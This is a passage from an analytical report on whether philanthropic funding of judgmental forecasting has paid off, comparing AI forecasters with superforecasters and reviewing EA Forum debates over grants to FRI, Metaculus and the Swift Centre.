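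On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see the current market price, and copying it already gives a good score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026 had done worse than the price, and that none had beaten it after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 forecasters would seem to beat the price by luck alone at the usual 5% level. The two that came closest to beating it were a Cassi AI system and the superforecaster median. So parity between the best AI and the best people on these questions partly means that neither could add much to the information already in the market price.

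Metaculus makes a more direct comparison, with people and AI systems answering the same questions at the same time. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a round in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus compared them with the ten bots that had finished highest and found that the professionals did better. Choosing the bots by final rank should have slightly favored the bots, since some of the top ten will have been lucky, and this makes the professionals' win more convincing.

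The two results are compatible. Metaculus tested a team of professionals on live questions about the news, while many of ForecastBench's questions come from data series, where a computer can look up how often similar changes happened before. The bots also relied on models from early 2026, and AI companies have since released stronger ones. The best AI forecasters have caught up with superforecasters on one major test and were behind professionals on another in the spring. Two years earlier, they were at best level with the general public.

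### What is better accuracy worth?

For a funder, it matters who caused an improvement. AI systems rose on ForecastBench because companies built better models and scaffolds. FRI measured that improvement, and its benchmark would have been equally worth funding if the AI systems had performed poorly. Metaculus already existed and had received $8.5 million in earlier platform grants, so its overall track record is little evidence of what another $2.75 million added. Mantic's grant is the easiest to test, at least in principle, because one can compare its system with the same language model before Mantic's changes.

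Differences in Brier scores are also hard to interpret without some arithmetic. If an event has a true probability *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected score is:

expected Brier score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. The 2024 gap between superforecasters and the public was 0.025, which has a square root of about 0.16. The gap is therefore the same as between someone who always gives the right probability and someone who always misses it by 16 percentage points. An error of that size could easily change a decision. But *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such comparisons, includes an AI system that scored 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters. That difference corresponds to an error of only about 5 points, and the review casts doubt on whether the result shows equal skill.

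A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge, who is also a superforecaster, commented on the forum that no important institution would respond differently to a 63% forecast than to a 65% one. This difference is worth 0.0004 by the formula. The grantmaker therefore saw little value in paying for further gains in calibration, and more value in getting institutions to adopt the habits that forecasting requires.

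The choice of questions limits these results further. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another AI system, criticizes ForecastBench for including questions about chess players' ratings and Metaculus for asking its bots about podcast rankings. Such questions are fine for measuring skill because they resolve quickly and are plentiful. But a good average score on them is weak evidence of skill at forecasting engineered pandemics, where forecasters have few past cases to learn from.

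In its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving asked for forecasts that are relevant as well as accurate, and noted that even a large change in a candidate's chance of winning an election gives most people nothing to act on. It preferred conditional forecasts, such as what emissions would be under a particular carbon tax. Rosenberg also finds these the most helpful to decision-makers, but they are much harder to score. If a government introduces the tax, researchers can check the forecast of emissions with the tax but not the forecast without it, even though the decision depended on the difference between the two.

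## Argument and testimony: has funded forecasting improved decisions?

Nobody appears to have compared decisions that used forecasts funded by Open Philanthropy with similar decisions that did not. The public evidence about the effect on decisions is mostly argument and testimony, much of it from two long disputes on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many participants in the disputes, including some of the harshest critics, make forecasts, fund forecasting or work in the field.

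### The reaction to Tereick's announcement

The first dispute began within two days of *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024), the forum version of the program's announcement. The user Grayden wrote that forecasting attracts effective altruists because many of them are curious, have technical backgrounds and like games, and asked for a robust case that it is a good use of charitable money. Marcus Abramovitch, then the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold, compared forecasting to the card game Magic: The Gathering, which is fun and somewhat related to useful skills. Another user, MWStory, asked who reads INFER's reports and whether its staff have a trusting relationship with senior officials, but no answer followed in the thread.

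Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that effective altruists' interest in forecasting is older than the game-like websites. He also guessed that forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive had redirected more charitable money in recent years than any other research. This may be true, but it's unclear how relevant it is to Tereick's program. In another comment, Tereick was inclined not to count long research reports on such questions as forecasting, because most of the work in them goes into things like establishing facts and analyzing arguments rather than quantifying uncertainty. He made a possible exception for "bio anchors", a report that estimated when transformative AI would arrive by comparing AI systems' computing power with that of brains, though it too came from long research rather than from a crowd answering questions on a platform.

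Tereick answered the critics on 29 February. He agreed that judgmental forecasting had been less successful than one might have expected ten years earlier. He also thought that if the program looked successful in five to ten years, it would probably be in large part because of hard thinking about its value to decision-makers.

His example of a success so far was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. He was certain that it had changed some effective altruists' beliefs, and through those beliefs some careers and spending, but he did not name a decision. A critic with the username SuperDuperForecasting had already pointed out that superforecasters worry much less about existential risk than most effective altruists do, and doubted that this had affected how the movement spends its money. Both could be right, since a few people can change careers without any large budget changing. Any decisions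 that did change were not necessarily better for it, since the tournament's superforecasters greatly underestimated, for instance, the speed of AI progress in mathematics.

Abramovitch also complained that the money had overwhelmingly gone to community websites rather than to teams of forecasters working on important questions. Tereick broadly agreed but disputed the word "overwhelmingly", writing that Open Philanthropy had never funded Manifold and that FRI is not a platform. The largest grants that another commenter listed total $23.1 million: $8.0 million to the University of Maryland for two platforms, $8.5 million to Metaculus and $6.6 million to FRI. Platforms therefore received about 71% of this money, which supports Tereick's more moderate wording.

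One reader asked why the program preferred forecasting to other ways of thinking about the future, such as scenario planning. Tereick was open to combining them with forecasting, but he worried that methods that don't use probabilities usually have no better evidence of effectiveness and a weaker theoretical basis. This is a fair point about accuracy, because nobody can score a scenario without a probability. It's less convincing about decisions, because there is little evidence that forecasting improves them either, and a scenario exercise might help officials notice a risk they hadn't thought to ask about.

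### Would useful forecasts find paying clients?

SuperDuperForecasting argued that organizations would pay consultancy rates for forecasts if they found them useful, and asked whether FRI had any commercial clients and how much Metaculus earned from clients compared with grants. Will Aldred, who worked for Metaculus, responded by asking why forecasting organizations would need commercial clients to reduce existential risk.

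Tereick took the objection seriously and said his team would ask far more often than other grantmakers why an applicant's project wasn't a business. But he did not consider the lack of a large industry conclusive. Forecasting with statistical models is already a big business in finance, marketing and sports, and he gave considerable weight to the idea that judgmental forecasting could have the same success if somebody solved a harder version of the problem. Perhaps nobody had paid to solve it because everyone was free-riding, waiting for someone else to bear the cost.

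Companies clearly pay for predictions from statistical models, so a general indifference to the future can't explain why few of them buy judgmental forecasts. But models have an advantage that is hard for judgmental forecasting to match. A retailer that predicts sales every day soon learns how good its model is, while a judgment about whether a government will fall within two years gives very little feedback.

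Free-riding explains underinvestment in research on forecasting methods better than underinvestment in individual forecasts. If a company paid to discover how to get better forecasts from its staff, its competitors could copy the method, which is a good reason for a charity to fund the research. But a buyer can keep an individual forecast secret, and Good Judgment does sell forecasts. The free-riding argument is stronger for forecasts of catastrophic risks, because most of the people whom a better pandemic forecast would protect will never buy one.

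Michael Dickens, another commenter, suggested that executives have bad incentives because they get only a small part of the gain when a good forecast raises the company's value, but all of the embarrassment when it shows they were wrong. MWStory objected that business owners, who would keep the gains, aren't buying forecasts either. Tereick was sympathetic to a similar list of explanations from the user MaxRa, including that powerful people may not want forecasters to contradict them. If that is the main obstacle, a funder can't remove it by making forecasts more accurate.

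Finally, Tereick pointed out that forecasting had received only about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending and would not have to become a multibillion-dollar industry to justify that. Later published totals support the figure, with a little over $44 million out of more than $4 billion going to forecasting, or about 1.1%. The small share means the program needed less success to justify its funding, but it doesn't show that the money did more good than it would have done elsewhere.

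### Forecasting compared with AI safety

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who was researching AI forecasting, made that comparison on 8 March, after Tereick had replied. Lifland thought that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants had much lower expected value than its AI safety grants, partly because forecasting work unrelated to AI would have little time to produce benefits. Lifland gave a roughly 15% chance that AI far beyond human ability would arrive by about 2027, with a median arrival date in the late 2030s.

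Lifland also thought that effective altruists overrate superforecasters. Grantmakers make forecasts when they judge whether a project will succeed, and few people would expect an outside superforecaster to do it better. Chess players are likewise the right people to predict the best move in a chess game. Superforecasters have their best record in geopolitics, and Lifland was unsure where long-range questions about AI fall between geopolitics and chess. Metaculus and INFER had shown little public impact for their cost, and Lifland doubted that their private influence made up for it.

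Lifland knew both fields well but made these judgments without calculating the value of either kind of grant. They are somewhat more credible because they went against Lifland's interests. Lifland had ties to Sage, the software developer to which the program gave $550,000 two months later.

Ozzie Gooen, who also works in the field, replied that forecasting, like accounting, rarely leads to one large, visible decision but steers an organization in better directions. Gooen took Open Philanthropy's continued purchases of forecasts on its own questions as a sign that the forecasts were useful. That inference is reasonable, since Tereick had confirmed that Open Philanthropy made earlier grants partly to inform its own decisions, but habit could also explain the purchases. Lifland said it would be wonderful if the platforms had helped effective altruists make better decisions, and asked for an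 analysis showing that they had.

*Is Forecasting a Promising EA Cause Area?* (Gooen and Lifland, 2024) includes second thoughts that Lifland had after a recorded conversation. He argued that if advanced AI is close, forecasting about other subjects loses much of its value. The effect on forecasting about AI is unclear, because its benefits have less time to build up but forecasters have more information and are closer to the most important decisions. The objection that little time remains is therefore weakest against FRI, which has spent most of its money on AI.

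### Tereick's defense of the expert panel

In November 2025 Tereick joined another argument, this time about FRI, a grantee. FRI had given its expert panel, LEAP, slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked which would best match reality. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario described AI close to human-level general intelligence. Bouchard argued that respondents who expected less had no suitable option, and that the wording might have pushed their answers upward.

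Tereick read the slow scenario as AI that does some of the tasks in many jobs without replacing the people who hold them. Anyone who expected less than that could still choose it as the best match. Besides, the average expert gave it a probability of only 28%, so most experts didn't seem to regard it as an extreme case. Tereick accepted that the question could have been worded better, perhaps with an option below all three scenarios. He also disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to FRI that year, presumably the one for $10 million, and had discussed LEAP with its staff several times.

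Tereick called FRI's summary of the answers slightly inaccurate but did not consider this a big issue. FRI still agreed to make clear that the probabilities referred to the best match. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, described a second problem, which was that the question had asked respondents to predict a future panel's verdict, not to give their own probability for each scenario. FRI then revised its report again to address this. Such corrections matter to an official who reads only the headline figure. Under the original question, "slow progress" would include a future in which AI hardly advances at all.

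### The closure of the Forecasting Fund

In a notice on the fund's page, Coefficient Giving gave the closure date as 30 March 2026 and added that it still makes its most important forecasting grants from other funds, such as the one for AI. It gave no reason for the closure, and neither it nor Tereick appears to have published one elsewhere. The closure is therefore not evidence that the grants had failed or that they had achieved their purpose.

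Coefficient Giving also remained willing to support some forecasting work outside its main grants. *Coefficient Giving*, a notice posted on 19 March 2026 by CSDE, a research center at the University of Washington, lists forecasting among the subjects for which the funder would support courses, fellowships and conferences.

One forum user welcomed the closure because other funds would presumably judge forecasting grants by the same criteria as their other grants. In the AI fund, forecasting grants would then compete directly with AI safety projects. Lifland had compared the two two years earlier. Abramovitch was also pleased, but still expected Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million in forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027.

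### The demand for tangible results

Abramovitch began a longer critique before the 2024 dispute and published it after the fund closed. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and Abramovitch argued that this should have produced visible results by then. Other charitable spending has moved hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and saved about 200,000 people from malaria, but Abramovitch saw no comparable case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. A funder can reasonably back long shots in the hope of a few big successes, but it has to stop when the successes don't come.

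A commenter replied that hens and malaria were the wrong comparison, because most forecasting money comes from people who want to reduce long-term risks and would not otherwise have spent it on hens or malaria. The commenter estimated that forecasting receives about $10 million a year of that money, and reached that figure only by including projects such as METR, which tests AI systems, and *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Lifland helped to write. Over a decade that would come to $100 million, so the two estimates are closer than they look. The annual figure seems too low for 2025, when the Forecasting Fund alone gave $15.9 million by another commenter's count.

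The objection about the source of the money is a good one, but forecasting still has to show better results than the alternatives. Those alternatives are other work on AI and catastrophic risks, rather than malaria nets.

People also disagreed about what they were judging. In the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Lifland largely agreed with the post about Tetlock-style forecasting, where many people each spend a little time on a precise question. Lifland saw more promise in work like *AI 2027*, whose main value lies in new ways of thinking about the future rather than particular numbers. Abramovitch was skeptical of that too, and feared that its aggressive predictions would make people who worry about AI look like the boy who cried wolf.

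### What FRI can show

Josh Rosenberg of FRI wrote the longest reply. His most concrete example is a call for proposals in which Open Philanthropy asked researchers for better AI benchmarks. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, after which the tests would no longer distinguish good systems from better ones. According to Rosenberg, this forecast helped inspire the call, and the call's public write-up cites the tournament.

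This is good evidence of influence because it connects a particular forecast to a particular decision and is publicly documented. But the decision-maker was Open Philanthropy, which was already paying FRI, and the tournament took place before Tereick arrived. The example doesn't show that forecasts can persuade an institution that had no prior interest in them.

Rosenberg also listed prominent citations, including the *International AI Safety Report*, reports by RAND, and articles in *The New York Times* and *The Economist*. Citations show that people find the research worth repeating, but not that anyone acts on it. A somewhat better sign is that other organizations seek FRI's help. METR (2025) worked with FRI on a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, because researchers disagreed about what METR's measurements of AI's ability to do AI research implied.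 METR started with a problem and then chose forecasting to work on it, which is the order Abramovitch had asked for.

The larger claims are about confidential work. Rosenberg said that FRI had influenced AI companies' policies on which safeguards they need as their models become more capable, advised senior US national security officials, and informed research at British and American government agencies. Rosenberg couldn't give details, although FRI had shared case studies with its funders. Such secrecy is normal for this kind of advice, and there is no reason to think the claims are false. But Rosenberg's job depends on the field, as Abramovitch pointed out, and outsiders can't check whether the companies and officials would have made the same decisions without the advice.

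They also can't check whether the changes were improvements. One critic feared that FRI had made the companies' policies worse, because superforecasters had put the risk of human extinction from AI so low. Rosenberg replied that the work with companies was mostly about AI's role in biological and cyber attacks, where superforecasters and specialists have so far tended to agree. This partly answers the objection, but both groups could still be wrong.

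Rosenberg had long hoped for far more impact than the field had achieved, and said that researchers still struggled to connect forecasts of a policy's effects with what decision-makers need. Forecasts are most useful alongside detailed reports that explain the arguments behind them, but many topics have no such report. Rosenberg was also unsure whether forecasting research would have enough impact in future. These admissions, coming from the head of the program's largest grantee, are more informative than the general claims of success.

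Another reader said that little of Rosenberg's defense would remain without AI, so funders should compare FRI with other AI safety work, which is a tougher standard. Rosenberg broadly agreed, but for evaluation preferred to compare FRI with think tanks and with providers of public data such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread over many users and hard to measure. The comparison is fair, but as Rosenberg conceded, think tanks rarely measure their effects well either.

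### What officials want

A Swift Centre representative objected to Abramovitch's figures, denying that the center had received millions in funding. However, the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting* records $2 million from another funder, the Future Fund, by July 2022. Neither account explains the difference.

In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, the center's executive director, a former adviser at the British Treasury, describes why officials ignore forecasts. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, so a precise probability answers a question they haven't asked. If a memo to a minister contains a raw percentage, the minister's office may send it back as too technical. People who build AI forecasting tools told the director that their users also wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities.

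Rosenberg's most hopeful prediction is that AI may soon make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. Cheaper forecasts would help people who know what to ask, like the staff of METR. They would help the officials in the essay less, unless AI also became good at choosing questions.

The director has a stake in this diagnosis because the Swift Centre sells workshops and projects to institutions, the kind of work that the director accuses funders of neglecting in the same essay. The Bank of England and the team that trains 50,000 British policy officials were both interested in workshops, but the director could not find the funding to provide them. Their interest is evidence of demand for training, though institutions that welcome a free workshop may not change how they make decisions.

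### Paying for forecasts or for better habits

The Founders Pledge grantmaker who saw little value in further gains in calibration similarly argued that the best case for funding forecasting is that it pays for institutions that reason well, with good forecasts as a by-product. While investigating a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, the grantmaker found that almost everyone interviewed shared this view. They valued the process because it makes people ask useful questions, state their disagreements openly and break their reasoning into parts. As an example of how this could work, the Swift Centre's director describes two colleagues who both call an event "likely", discover that their probabilities are 40 percentage points apart, and start to talk about why.

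If this is right, Brier scores measure the wrong thing, and a funder should look at how institutions deliberate before and after they take up forecasting. The interviews can't show this because they mostly record what people expected to gain. The grantmaker also thought it was too early to conclude that forecasting had failed. According to Rosenberg, most of the work inside institutions started in the last few years, so this argument is more persuasive there than for platforms and tournaments, which have existed for much longer.

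Other testimony is discouraging. Someone whose team provides forecasting to organizations reported knowing of more than 150 organizations that had forecasts, including some of the world's largest companies, and said the forecasts had not changed their decisions. The team now tries to build forecasts into other work instead of delivering them separately. This account deserves some weight because the person would profit from reporting success.

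The clearest example of a practical use came from an economist involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, a site that collects forecasts of research results. Before running an experiment, the economist asks other people how large the effect will be and uses their answers to decide how many participants to recruit. Because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, a researcher who expects an effect twice as large as the real one will recruit only a quarter of the people needed. In the platform's data, averaging several people's forecasts reduced the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments reduced it to roughly 16% of the original.

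In this case, anyone can calculate how a better forecast changes the decision. Few decisions about catastrophic risks follow such a simple formula, and the platform got little of its money from effective altruist funders. The same economist is now planning a randomized trial of how forecasts affect decisions.
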